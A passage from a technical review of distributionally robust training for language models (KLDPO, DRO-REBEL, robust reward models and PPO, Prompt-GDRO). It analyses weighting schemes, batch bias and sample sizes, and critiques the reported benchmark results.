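The fixed-λ shortcut has its main language-model tests outside PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains no reward model and fits the policy to recorded comparisons. Its loss on a comparison is −ln σ(β · h), where h measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to π0, than that of the rejected one. KLDPO, the KL variant of the method by Xu and colleagues, weights each comparison in proportion to

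exp(ℓ_i/τ)

and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The exact worst-case weights have this form for one particular τ, namely the λ* that fits the radius and the current losses. KLDPO keeps τ constant, so the radius varies during training and nobody chooses it. At the start, when the policy equals π0, every loss is ln 2 and the weights are uniform.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the same weights to REBEL, an online method that replaces PPO's update with a regression. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt. The loss is the squared gap between the responses' reward difference and the change in their relative log-probability divided by a step size. The robust versions are called DRO-REBEL, and the KL version fixes τ as KLDPO does. KLDPO and DRO-REBEL are preference-regression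 methods with no clipped ratio or critic, so their results are only indirect evidence about PPO.

In these methods, a high loss means that the policy fits a comparison badly, not necessarily that either response is bad. At the first step of a REBEL round, the policy has not yet moved, so the loss is the squared reward difference. The KL weights are then largest for the pairs with the widest reward gaps, even if both responses are good.

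In both methods, the envelope theorem requires treating the weights as constants. If automatic differentiation differentiates the weights too, the gradient gains an extra term, the weighted covariance of ℓ and ∇ℓ divided by τ, which makes the adversary stronger than τ implies. Neither paper's pseudocode specifies whether to hold the weights constant.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences derived from one reward model and tested it on public benchmarks. With τ = 0.01, KLDPO scored 0.75 on instruction following against 0.62 for DPO, and 0.22 on competition mathematics against 0.03, but it scored lower on multistep reasoning, 0.36 against 0.44. A temperature this low concentrates the weight on few comparisons, so KLDPO may have done better partly because it changed the model less. The main comparison does not include the model before fine-tuning. In a test of preference shift,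 which is closer to the method's purpose, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mixed rewards for fear and anger, then changed the mix. DPO's reward fell as the mix moved away from the training one, while KLDPO's stayed roughly stable.

Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion test and found their chi-squared variant the most stable. In every batch, that variant sorts the losses and searches for the solution to a one-dimensional problem, while the KL variant fixes τ. Because the two variants differ in both set and solver, the test does not show which of these explains the difference in stability. The formula for the chi-squared search also needs correcting before reuse. Sahu and Wells minimise η + √(2ε · mean of (ℓ − η)₊²) over η, where ε is the radius and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. For radii below one half, this expression has no minimum because it falls without limit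 as η decreases. With their definition of the divergence, the factor 2ε should be 1 + ε.

### Batches that miss the bad cases

The worst-case value computed from a batch is too high on average, even though the batch's average value is unbiased. In the two-unknown dual for φ-divergences, the expression to be maximised is an ordinary average over prompts for any fixed λ and η, so a batch estimates it without bias. But λ and η are maximised over separately for each batch, and the average of these maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. Levy and colleagues give this argument in terms of losses, where the batch's worst-case loss is too low on average.

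The population with 5 per cent failures shows the size of the error. Its average value is 0.95, and its worst-case value at ρ = 0.1 is 0.827.

| Prompts per batch | Batches with no failed prompt | Average worst-case value computed from a batch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66 per cent | 0.891 |
| 32 | 19 per cent | 0.846 |
| 128 | 0.1 per cent | 0.829 |

Batches of eight prompts capture less than half of the true drop from 0.95. Two-thirds of them contain no failure for the adversary to upweight.

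Levy and colleagues bound the bias for losses between 0 and B. Their analysis covers conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR corresponds to an adversary that can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α.

| Adversary | Bias at most, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | B/√(αn) |
| Chi-squared ball of radius ρ | B · √((1 + ρ) · ln n / n) |
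| Chi-squared penalty with fixed λ | B²/(λn) |
| Any φ-divergence, KL included, if losses vary smoothly | G/n |

In the last row, G limits how fast the loss changes across outcomes ordered from best to worst. A loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 jumps somewhere in that order, so the bound does not cover it. Such losses make the first three bounds tight, up to constants and logarithms. Mandal and colleagues adapt the technique to total variation and obtain a bias of order √(ln n / n).

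Both these bounds and the variance results favour a fixed penalty over a fixed radius, at least for chi-squared sets. The variance of the batch gradient falls in proportion to 1/n with a fixed penalty, but Levy and colleagues construct cases with a fixed radius in which it stays above a constant multiple of ρ however large the batch. They prove nothing comparable for a KL ball.

Multilevel Monte Carlo can remove almost all of the bias. The estimator starts from the robust gradient of a small batch and adds a correction at a randomly chosen larger size. The correction is the robust gradient on the larger batch minus the average of the gradients on its two halves, divided by the probability of having chosen that size. On average this matches the gradient of a very large batch, while the expected number of samples grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. In practice the corrections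 added so much variance that plain batches of a well-tuned size worked better. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on digit images and ImageNet with CVaR and chi-squared sets, and the bias was negligible at batches as small as 10. Linear classifiers are an easy test, though, and failures rarer than one in ten batches would need larger batches.

Small batches also limit the useful radius. For n equally weighted prompts, the threshold at which the adversary can put all its weight on the worst outcome is at most ln n. Any larger radius leaves the adversary unconstrained, and training follows the worst prompt in each batch. The limit is 6.2 for 512 prompts but only 1.4 for four, so a trainer that splits a batch across processors should compute the weights on the whole batch. If λ is learned and ρ exceeds ln n, the estimated slope is always negative and λ falls to its lower bound. Xu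 and colleagues set aside the case λ* = 0, arguing that the worst outcome usually has a probability close to zero, but in a batch that probability is at least 1/n.

### A sampled reward is not a prompt's value

The adversary should act on V(x), the policy's expected reward on a prompt, but PPO often draws a single response per prompt. Putting that response's reward R into the exponential in place of V(x) changes the objective, because the exponential of an average is smaller than the average of exponentials. Take a prompt that the policy solves half the time, with λ = 0.5. Its value is 0.5, but the formula with single rewards gives

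−0.5 · ln(0.5 · e⁰ + 0.5 · e⁻²) ≈ 0.28.

The adversary would then rank this prompt below one on which the policy earns 0.3 every time. Training would push the policy towards consistent but mediocre rewards, which protects against the policy's own randomness rather than against a shift in prompts.

Averaging k responses before taking the exponential reduces the error to roughly σ²/(2λk), where σ² is the variance of the reward on that prompt. In the example, the formula gives 0.44 with four responses and 0.48 with sixteen. GRPO already samples a group of responses per prompt, so it can compute these averages without extra sampling. PPO could use the critic's prediction at the start of the response instead, but the critic's errors would then affect the estimate. The policy algorithm by Mandal and colleagues sets each prompt's weight from one sampled response but uses the gradient of the expected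 value. A practical PPO step also estimates that gradient from a sampled response, often the same one that set the weight, which introduces a further error.

### Weights that differ between responses

Suppose a developer accepts protection against the policy's randomness and lets the adversary reweight prompts and responses jointly. With a fixed λ the objective is

J(θ) = −λ · ln E[exp(−R(x, y)/λ)], with x from P and y from π_θ.

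In DPO or REBEL the loss on a given pair of responses depends directly on θ, so the envelope theorem leads to a weighted sum of loss gradients. Here R does not depend on θ at all. The policy enters through the distribution that the adversary reweights. With w = exp(−R/λ)/E[exp(−R/λ)], differentiating gives

∇J = −λ · E[w · ∇ ln π_θ(y|x)].

The update lowers the probability of the responses that the adversary would favour. A trainer who merely weights the usual update for each sampled response computes E[w · (R − b) · ∇ ln π_θ(y|x)] instead, where b is the baseline. The two differ by

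E[w · (R − b + λ) · ∇ ln π_θ(y|x)],

which is not zero in general.

On the prompt with a 50 per cent success rate and λ = 0.5, the weighted update can move the policy towards failure if it has no baseline. A success has weight 0.24 and a failure 1.76. The true gradient multiplies these weights by −0.5, giving coefficients of −0.12 for the success and −0.88 for the failure, so it moves the policy towards success. Adding 1 to both rewards leaves the weights and the true gradient unchanged. But the weighted update with no baseline multiplies each weight by its reward, giving 0.24 · 2 = 0.48 for the success and 1.76 · 1 = 1.76 for the failure, so the policy moves towards failure. Restoring a baseline midway between the two rewards corrects the direction, but the step is still about 30 per cent too long.

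In ordinary policy gradients, the baseline does not bias the gradient because ∇ ln π averages to zero over the responses to a prompt. With reweighting, this holds only if all responses to a prompt share one weight. A sound implementation therefore estimates V(x) from the group's mean or the critic, computes one weight per prompt, and applies it to every response. If the group mean is used, each response still slightly affects its own weight, but this effect shrinks as the group grows.

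### Sample sizes for strong adversaries

Xu and colleagues, Sahu and Wells, and Qi and colleagues all prove guarantees for KL sets that weaken exponentially as λ falls. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, Xu and colleagues bound the squared error in KLDPO's parameters by a constant times √(exp(L/λ)/n), where L is the largest possible loss, λ is the lowest value that the dual variable may take, and n is the number of comparisons. To keep this bound constant, n must grow in proportion to exp(L/λ). With L = 1, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the required n by about 3,000. The true dependence is probably steeper, because applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to exponentials as large as exp(L/λ) gives exp(2L/λ) under the square root. Xu and colleagues' bound for a Wasserstein set has no such exponential factor, nor does the G/n bound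 by Levy and colleagues, though the latter requires losses that vary smoothly.

Sahu and Wells find another gap in the proof. The proof shows that the batch loss is close to the true loss for one fixed policy, then applies this to the policy fitted on the same data, which requires closeness for all policies at once. They supply that step and improve the squared error from order √(d/n) to order d/n, up to logarithms, where d is the number of parameters. They conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency. That holds for the dependence on n, but for KL sets the constant still contains an exponential in 1/λ. The variance bound of Qi and colleagues contains the same factor, exp(2C/λ₀) for losses of size at most C.

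The exponential makes estimation from small batches difficult because a rare outcome can receive much of the adversary's weight. For example, if λ = 0.1 and an outcome with probability e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000) has loss 1 while everything else has loss 0, that outcome receives half of the weight. With a batch size of 512, only about one batch in 43 would contain it, and the others would miss half of the correct gradient.

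How much this matters depends on the radius. The adversary in that example needs a radius of about 4.3. In the four-prompt example at ρ = 0.1, λ is 0.888 and the exponential factor is only about 3, so the problem does not arise for KL balls of moderate radius. It does arise in KLDPO's experiments. The DPO loss starts at ln 2, so L is at least 0.69, and at τ = 0.01 the factor exp(L/τ) exceeds 10³⁰. The sample-size theory therefore does not explain KLDPO's benchmark gains at that temperature.

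## Protecting against a shift in prompts

Users' prompts may differ from the ones developers collected. Mandal and colleagues (ICML 2026) fit the reward model and then optimise the policy, making both stages robust to this shift. Their theorems and main experiments use total variation sets, and a few of their reward models use chi-squared sets. None of their experiments uses a KL ball.

### Two worst cases in sequence

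The first stage starts from comparisons (x, y⁺, y⁻), in which an annotator preferred response y⁺ to y⁻. With P as the distribution of these comparisons and D as the chosen divergence, the robust reward model solves

minimise over r: max over Q of E_Q[−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

Each training step draws a batch, computes the worst-case weights within it from scratch, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. For a linear reward model, the method returns the average of the parameters over all steps. For neural networks, Mandal and colleagues keep the best model from training.

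The second stage takes the fitted reward r̂ and solves

maximise over π: min over Q of E_Q[V(x)], where V(x) = E_y[r̂(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))],

with Q now ranging over distributions of prompts within ρ of the estimate. The two stages could have different radii, but the experiments always use the same one.

If a policy could set its answers to each prompt independently, this second worst case would not change the ideal solution. The closed-form policy, proportional to π0 · exp(r̂/β), maximises V(x) on every prompt, so it also maximises E_Q[V] for every Q. Prompt weights matter only when better answers to one prompt mean worse answers to another, because the prompts share parameters or training time is short.

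For their analysis, Mandal and colleagues use natural policy gradient instead of PPO. An ordinary gradient step measures its length in parameters. A natural gradient step measures it by how much the policy's output distribution changes, using the Fisher information matrix F(x) = E_y[∇ ln π(y|x) · ∇ ln π(y|x)ᵀ]. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw n prompts and sample one response to each from the current policy.
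2. Score each response as r̂ − β · ln(π/π0), and find the weights q inside the ball that make the weighted sum of scores lowest.
3. Compute the weighted gradient g = Σ q_i · ∇V(x_i) and the weighted Fisher matrix G = Σ q_i · F(x_i).
4. Add η · G⁺g to the parameters, where η is the step size and G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of G.

The direction G⁺g is also a vector w for which w · ∇ ln π(y|x) best predicts the scores in a weighted regression. The regression's remaining error, written apx in the theorem, limits how close the policy can get to the optimum.

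### What the guarantees assume

According to the first theorem, a linear reward model comes within ε of the best worst-case loss after about 1/ε² steps with batches of about 1/ε² comparisons. For the policy, the second theorem gives about ln(1/ε) steps with batches of about 1/ε⁴ prompts. Ignoring logarithms, both stages would need 1/ε⁴ samples in total. The policy result rests on several assumptions:

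- The policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation.
- The current policy always covers the optimal one: it gives enough probability to the optimal policy's responses to keep the weighted average of the squared probability ratio below a constant.
- The weighted Fisher matrix has no eigenvalue below some σ > 0.
- No prompt in a batch ever has a weight below q_min > 0, and every prompt has a probability of at least ν under P.

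The proof tracks the average KL divergence from the optimal robust policy to the current one. Each step multiplies this divergence by 1 − ηβ · q_min and adds some error. After many steps, two error terms remain, one proportional to √apx/(n · q_min²) and the other to 1/(q_min · √n).

The assumption about q_min undermines the stated rates. The weights in a batch of n prompts sum to 1, so q_min is at most 1/n. Substituting this makes the first error term at least proportional to n and the second at least proportional to √n. Larger batches therefore loosen the bound, although the theorem relies on them to tighten it. The number of steps also depends on q_min, since each step multiplies the divergence by at best 1 − ηβ/n. With total variation, q_min can be zero, because the adversary takes probability from the best prompt first, and that prompt starts with a weight of only 1/n. For a batch of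 eight, the per-device size in the PPO runs, any radius of 0.125 or more can leave the best prompt with no weight.

The reward theorem has a different problem. It depends on the √(ln n/n) bound on batch bias for total variation, whose proof uses the mean of a density on [0, 1] as an upper bound on its root-mean-square, when it is a lower bound. For example, suppose one comparison in a million has loss 1, the rest have loss 0, and ρ = 0.5. The true worst-case loss is just above 0.5, but a batch of 10,000 misses the bad comparison 99 per cent of the time and then gives a loss of 0. The bias is therefore about 0.495, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.22. If losses vary smoothly, the general bound by Levy and colleagues gives a bias of order 1/n and could repair the theorem, but smoothness would be an extra assumption.

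### From natural gradients to reweighted PPO

In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues replaced natural gradients with PPO from the open-source library TRL, using clipping and no Fisher matrix. They trained neural networks through low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to a frozen model). They also started from an instruction-tuned model, whereas the algorithm they analysed starts from a policy that gives every response the same probability. Because of these differences, the theorems would not cover the PPO runs even if they were corrected. Sahu and Wells prefer regression because PPO relies on clipping and value networks and is sensitive to implementation details.

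Switching to a KL ball would change only the second step of the algorithm. The weights would become proportional to exp(−value/λ), with λ found by bisection as before. Every prompt would then have a weight of at least exp(−(v_max − v_min)/λ)/n, where v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values in the batch. No weight would be zero, but q_min would still be at most 1/n.

KL weights would also improve one constant in the policy theorem. For total variation, the bound on the final gap contains the factor √(1 + 4ρ²/ν), which grows with the number of prompts and is about 14 for 5,000 equally likely prompts at ρ = 0.1. For a KL ball, the quantity under the root is at most exp((v_max − v_min)/λ). This limit does not depend on the number of prompts, and it is about 3 in the four-prompt example at ρ = 0.1.

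The radii also need converting. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL ball of radius ρ lies inside a total variation ball of radius √(ρ/2), so a KL ball of radius 0.08 or less is guaranteed to lie inside a total variation ball of radius 0.2.

### Where the weight enters the update

Let w = n · q be the multiplier for one prompt, which must scale the reward and the drift penalty together.

In PPO, the drift penalty is already part of the reward, but the critic complicates matters. Let R be the total reward and b the critic's prediction of the unweighted reward. Multiplying only the reward gives

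w · R − b = w · (R − b) + (w − 1) · b.

Suppose w = 1.79 and both R and b are 0.8. The response was exactly as good as predicted, yet its advantage, wR − b, is 0.63 instead of 0. The extra term depends only on the prompt and the text so far, so it averages out over many samples. In a single batch, however, it raises the probability of whatever response the policy gave. A critic trained on weighted rewards would also have to predict weights that change from batch to batch. Multiplying the advantage R − b by w avoids both problems.

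In GRPO, standardisation cancels a weight on the rewards, so there too the multiplier belongs on the finished advantage. With m and s as the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's group of rewards,

(w · r_i − w · m) / (w · s) = (r_i − m) / s.

The adversary could multiply a prompt's rewards by 100 without changing the update, apart from the tiny constant that implementations add to s.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, apply a prompt multiplier after standardisation for the same reason, though their method has no adversary. They want at least one of k attempts at a problem to succeed. For pass-or-fail rewards, they prove that this objective has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with each prompt's rewards scaled by k · (1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. Dividing β by the same factor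 would give the same policy.

Because of this equivalence, the drift penalty in GRPO's loss needs the same multiplier as the advantages. If the trainer multiplies a prompt's advantages by w but not its penalty, the prompt's effective policy KL coefficient is β/w. With β = 0.05 and the weights from the four-prompt example at ρ = 0.1, this coefficient ranges from 0.086 on the best prompt to 0.028 on the failed one. The policy could then drift furthest on the prompt with the lowest reward. Matrenok and colleagues want the coefficient to differ between prompts in this way, but the worst-case objective does not require it.

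Weighting one component of the reward causes a subtler distortion. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, examines a length penalty whose weight depends on the prompt's difficulty. If the trainer adds the weighted penalty to the correctness reward and then standardises the sum, the weight cancels whenever all responses to a prompt are equally correct. Standardisation also shrinks the penalty most on prompts of intermediate difficulty, where correctness varies most. Standardising the two components separately and applying the weight afterwards fixes this.

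GRPO's own reweighting can counteract even a correctly placed multiplier. For pass-or-fail rewards with success rate p, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 per cent. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, maximises the average of p.

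For two prompts with success rates of 50 and 95 per cent, a KL adversary with a radius of 0.046 gives multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which makes the total factors 2.6 and 3.2, so the easier prompt still has the larger factor. A trainer can drop the division, or keep it and compute the worst-case weights from 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. Either choice makes the update match the gradient of a well-defined worst case.

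### Reward models at different radii

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, using 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a public preference dataset. The main test, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two fixed responses higher, so random guessing would score about 50 out of 100. The table shows average scores for total variation sets, with standard errors where there were five runs.

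| Radius ρ | Gemma-2B, five runs | Gemma-2B, single run | Mistral-7B, single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The best five-run average exceeds the standard model's by 0.6 points, which is within the error. At ρ = 0.2, worst-case training raised the score on reasoning from 66.8 to 71.4, about two standard errors, but lowered the score on hard chat questions from 45.0 to 42.5, about three and a half standard errors. Hard chat was the weakest of the standard model's four categories. On Mistral-7B, worst-case training did not improve on the standard model at any radius.

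Judging by the single Gemma-2B runs alone, any radius would have seemed safe. The five-run error at ρ = 1.0 implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, so a single run could score 73.4 even if the mean were 46.4. Single runs with chi-squared sets, trained without one component of the dataset, followed a similar pattern. The standard model scored 73.0, compared with 74.5 at a radius of 0.2 and 56.5 at 0.4.

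Contradictory labels are a plausible cause of the collapse at large radii. At ρ = 1.0, the adversary can put all its weight on the comparison with the highest loss. If the data contain the same pair of responses twice, with opposite labels, one of the two losses is always at least ln 2. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of exactly ln 2 on every comparison, so it is optimal. Wrong labels could have a similar effect at smaller radii, because the comparisons that a good model fits worst are often mislabelled. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, 99 per cent of batches of 16 would contain at least one wrong label. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline more generally to the very large class of shifts that the model must withstand, and no experiment separates label noise from other causes.

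### PPO at different radii

For PPO, they used 5,000 items from the same dataset and the reward model fitted at the same radius. They tested outside the training distribution on MT-Bench and on HHH Alignment, a set of comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The Gemma-2B figures include error estimates, but they do not report the number of runs. The Mistral-7B figures come from single runs.

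| Radius ρ | HHH, Gemma-2B | MT-Bench, Gemma-2B | HHH, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 42.1 | 31.3 |
| 0.1 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| 0.2 | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 0.4 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 | 37.0 | 44.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.2 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 0.8 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 59.6 ± 0.4 | 51.9 | 54.0 |
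| 1.0 | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 44.0 | 32.9 |

At ρ = 0.1, the gains over standard PPO on Gemma-2B are 1.2 points on HHH (about two standard errors) and 1.7 on MT-Bench (about one and a half). This radius gave the best results of the six tested, and at ρ = 0.2 both scores are slightly below those of standard PPO. The HHH score from each single run matches a whole number of correct answers out of 216, so 1.2 points is fewer than three test items. An earlier single run at ρ = 0.1 scored 64.7 on MT-Bench against 59.8 for standard PPO, but most of that 4.9-point gain disappeared in repeated runs.

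The Mistral-7B gains look much larger, up to 26.5 points, but the standard policy scored only 31.3 on MT-Bench. If these scores are accuracies on pairs, as they appear to be, that policy ranked the worse answer higher in more than two-thirds of cases. The scores also rise and fall without any pattern as ρ grows. Unstable training explains these results at least as well as robustness does.

Mandal and colleagues score a policy on RewardBench by how often it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In single runs on Gemma-2B, the reasoning score rose from 45.9 to 55.9 at ρ = 0.1. The whole gain came from the mathematics subset, which rose from 14.1 to 38.3, while the scores in all six programming languages fell. Both mathematics scores are well below the 50 expected from guessing, so the policy's probabilities on that subset must reflect something other than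 correctness, perhaps length or style.

### Why PPO hardly reacts to the radius

At ρ = 1.0, the average reward model is no better than guessing, yet PPO on Gemma-2B scores within half a point of the standard policy on both tests. The experiments do not test any of the several possible explanations.

The policy may have moved very little. PPO made one pass over 5,000 items, which took about ten minutes on eight GPUs, compared with six hours for a reward model. The scores may therefore mostly reflect the starting Gemma-2B model. Robust DPO, trained on 400,000 comparisons with total variation sets, was more sensitive to the radius. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback rose from 60.9 with standard DPO to 64.4 at ρ = 0.8. On HHH it rose from 69.2 to 70.6, then fell to 64.5 at ρ = 1.0. This comparison is only suggestive, because DPO and PPO differ in algorithm as well as in the amount of data used. Scoring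 Gemma-2B before training and measuring each policy's KL divergence from π0 would test the explanation directly.

The PPO runs may also have used reward models that had not collapsed. The single Gemma-2B reward model at ρ = 1.0 scored 73.4, so a policy trained on it would have had a sound reward.

The weights themselves may be poor guides to where the policy is weak, because they depend on the arbitrary reward offsets between prompts.

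Finally, the tests may miss the relevant changes. Ranking two fixed responses does not measure the quality of the text a policy writes, which is what PPO optimises.

The experiments also do not show which stage produced the gains at ρ = 0.1, because the robust runs changed both the reward model and the policy update. Training standard PPO on the robust reward model, and robust PPO on the standard one, would separate the two effects.

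## Reweighting groups of prompts as training proceeds

When a trainer solves for the worst case afresh in each batch, nothing carries over to the next, so a batch that happens to contain no failures does nothing to correct them. An alternative is to sort prompts into groups, store one weight per group and adjust the weights throughout training. With L_b as the average loss in group b, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) solves

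minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_b · L_b(θ),

where q can be any set of group weights that sum to 1. The set has no radius, so the adversary may put everything on the worst group. A multiplicative-weights adversary moves there gradually. After each step it multiplies every q_b by exp(η · L_b), where η is its step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A group whose loss stays 0.1 above another's for 100 steps gains a factor of exp(10η) over it.

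Group DRO became popular in supervised learning, where it needs a group label for every training and validation example, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). It also needs strong weight decay and early stopping to keep the network from overfitting the smallest groups.

### A soft maximum over groups

For fixed losses, the Gibbs step that produced the KL dual also gives

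max over q of { Σ q_b · L_b + H(q)/η } = (1/η) · ln Σ exp(η · L_b),

where H(q) = −Σ q_b · ln q_b is the entropy of the weights. The maximising weights are proportional to exp(η · L_b). With B groups, H(q) equals ln B − KL(q‖uniform), so this is the penalised KL form with λ = 1/η and equal group weights as P, plus a constant. Panaganti and colleagues show that the result exceeds the worst group's loss by at most (ln B)/η.

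Repeated multiplication pushes the weights past this soft maximum. If the losses stayed constant, the weights after t steps would be proportional to exp(ηt · L_b), which corresponds to a temperature of 1/(ηt), and they would eventually concentrate on the worst group. If the adversary exponentiates a moving average of the losses instead of their running total, the temperature stays at 1/η.

### Prompt-GDRO step by step

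Panaganti and colleagues form groups from the model's own success rate, which removes the need for labels. They trained Qwen3-Base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO 14.1k, a set of about 14,100 mathematics problems in English, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. Each batch had 256 prompts with four responses each. Their method for reweighting prompts, Prompt-GDRO, runs as follows:

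1. At each visit to a prompt, record whether at least one of eight responses is correct. The average over recent visits estimates pass@8 and puts the prompt into one of ten equal bins, from bin 0 (below 0.1) to bin 9 (0.9 and above).
2. Move a prompt to another bin only if its estimate passes the boundary by a set margin, so that noise does not flip it back and forth.
3. Average the loss over each bin's prompts in the batch, and update a moving average S_b in which the newest batch counts for 12 per cent.
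4. Compute the bin's weight, ω_b = exp(0.65 · S_b), with limits on S_b and a cap of 15 on the weight.
5. Multiply each prompt's standardised advantages by its bin's weight.

The first step needs eight responses per visit, although training samples four, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The weights come from the EXP3 family of bandit algorithms, which learn only from the options they try. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2022), the trainer draws one group per step and divides that group's loss by the probability of drawing it. Prompt-GDRO instead observes every bin present in the batch.

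Applying ω_b to individual prompts also changes the ambiguity set. If bin b holds a share p_b of the batch, its total influence is proportional to p_b · exp(0.65 · S_b). When S_b tracks the bin's mean loss, these are the worst-case weights for a KL penalty centred on the batch's own mix of bins, with λ = 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54. Panaganti and colleagues instead analyse an entropy term centred on equal weights. The difference matters for rare bins. A bin with 2 per cent of the prompts and twice the multiplier of the others has only 4 per cent of the influence.

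Another setting has the opposite effect. It divides each bin's loss by the bin's share of the batch, which is meant to stop common bins from dominating. The division is unnecessary because a mean loss does not grow with the number of prompts in the bin. Suppose two bins both have a mean loss of 0.1, and one holds half of the batch while the other holds 5 per cent. After the division their scores are 0.2 and 2, and their weights are 1.14 and 3.67, so the second bin gets more weight only because it is rare.

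### What the loss score measures

The stated loss of a response is the negative of its clipped objective, averaged over its tokens, plus 0.001 times the KL divergence from π0. A prompt's loss is the mean over its responses. At the first update after sampling, every probability ratio is one, so a response's clipped objective equals its advantage A_i. Standardised advantages average zero within a prompt, so the prompt's loss at that update does not depend on the reward, whether the model solved the problem in none, two or all four of its attempts.

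Only the KL term is left. A drift of 10 nats adds 0.01 to the loss, which by itself would raise the weight by 0.65 per cent and leave the weights almost equal. But the configuration also divides by the bin's share of the batch, so the same drift in a bin with 1 per cent of the batch gives a score of 1 and a weight of 1.9. Taken literally, the formula gives high weight to bins that are rare or where the policy has drifted far from the reference, rather than to bins where the model fails.

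Later passes over the same batch change the ratios, so the average is no longer zero. The loss is negative for prompts where the update has already made the better responses more likely. The reward part stays at zero for prompts whose responses all earned the same reward, so the score still does not distinguish prompts where every response failed from prompts where every response succeeded.

The paper doesn't specify which quantity the runs used. It includes the adversary's computing time in the stage that computes advantages (0.355 seconds per step for the 4B model, against 0.043 for plain GRPO), which comes before the policy changes. At that point the stated loss contains no reward, but a footnote allows the group loss to be the negative of the expected reward, which would be a sensible signal.

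Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Multi-Task GRPO*. GRPO's objective can be zero both when all responses are wrong and when all are right, so they update the group weights from rewards and use the GRPO loss only to update the policy.

### Allocating rollouts under a fixed budget

Panaganti and colleagues' other method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights alone and chooses how many responses to sample per prompt in each bin, between 2 and 12, with an average of 4. They tested it separately from Prompt-GDRO. The argument for it concerns noise. If v_b is the gradient variance from a single response in bin b, then averaging n_b responses reduces it to about v_b/n_b. The best allocation solves

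minimise Σ p_b · v_b/n_b, subject to Σ p_b · n_b = 4.

Introducing a Lagrange multiplier μ for the total number of responses and setting the derivative to zero gives v_b/n_b² = μ, so n_b is proportional to √v_b. If half of the prompts have variance 1 and half have variance 9, the rule assigns 2 responses to each low-variance prompt and 6 to each high-variance prompt. The objective is then 1.00, compared with 1.25 when every prompt gets 4 responses.

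The implementation keeps weights over the eleven possible counts for every bin rather than computing this rule directly. It raises μ when a batch exceeds the budget and uses dynamic programming to pick a combination of counts that meets the budget exactly. The stated utility of a count is minus the bin's average loss. Averaging more responses makes that estimate less noisy but does not systematically raise it, so this utility gives little reason to allocate more responses to one bin than to another. According to a remark in the appendix, the actual runs used a substitute such as the variance of rewards or advantages.

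The controller reduces noise for the trainer rather than picking a bad case for the policy, although the paper calls it an adversary. Later work treats the problem as ordinary optimisation. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's success probability and chooses the rollout counts that minimise total gradient variance. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) uses the same Lagrangian for single prompts instead of bins, and *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) maximises an expected training utility under plain GRPO's total budget.

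Panaganti and colleagues report that, at step 300, the 4B run gave over 80 per cent of its budget to bins 5 and above, which held less than 20 per cent of the data, and that rare prompts received up to ten times the uniform number of responses. Neither figure can describe the compute actually used. With a maximum of 12 responses per prompt and an average of 4, a fifth of the prompts can take at most 60 per cent of the responses, and no prompt can get more than three times the uniform number. The 80 per cent was probably calculated by adding up per-prompt counts over bins without weighting them by the number of prompts in each bin.

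### Results on Qwen3-Base

Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and mean@8 is the average accuracy across the eight. The mean@8 column covers five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

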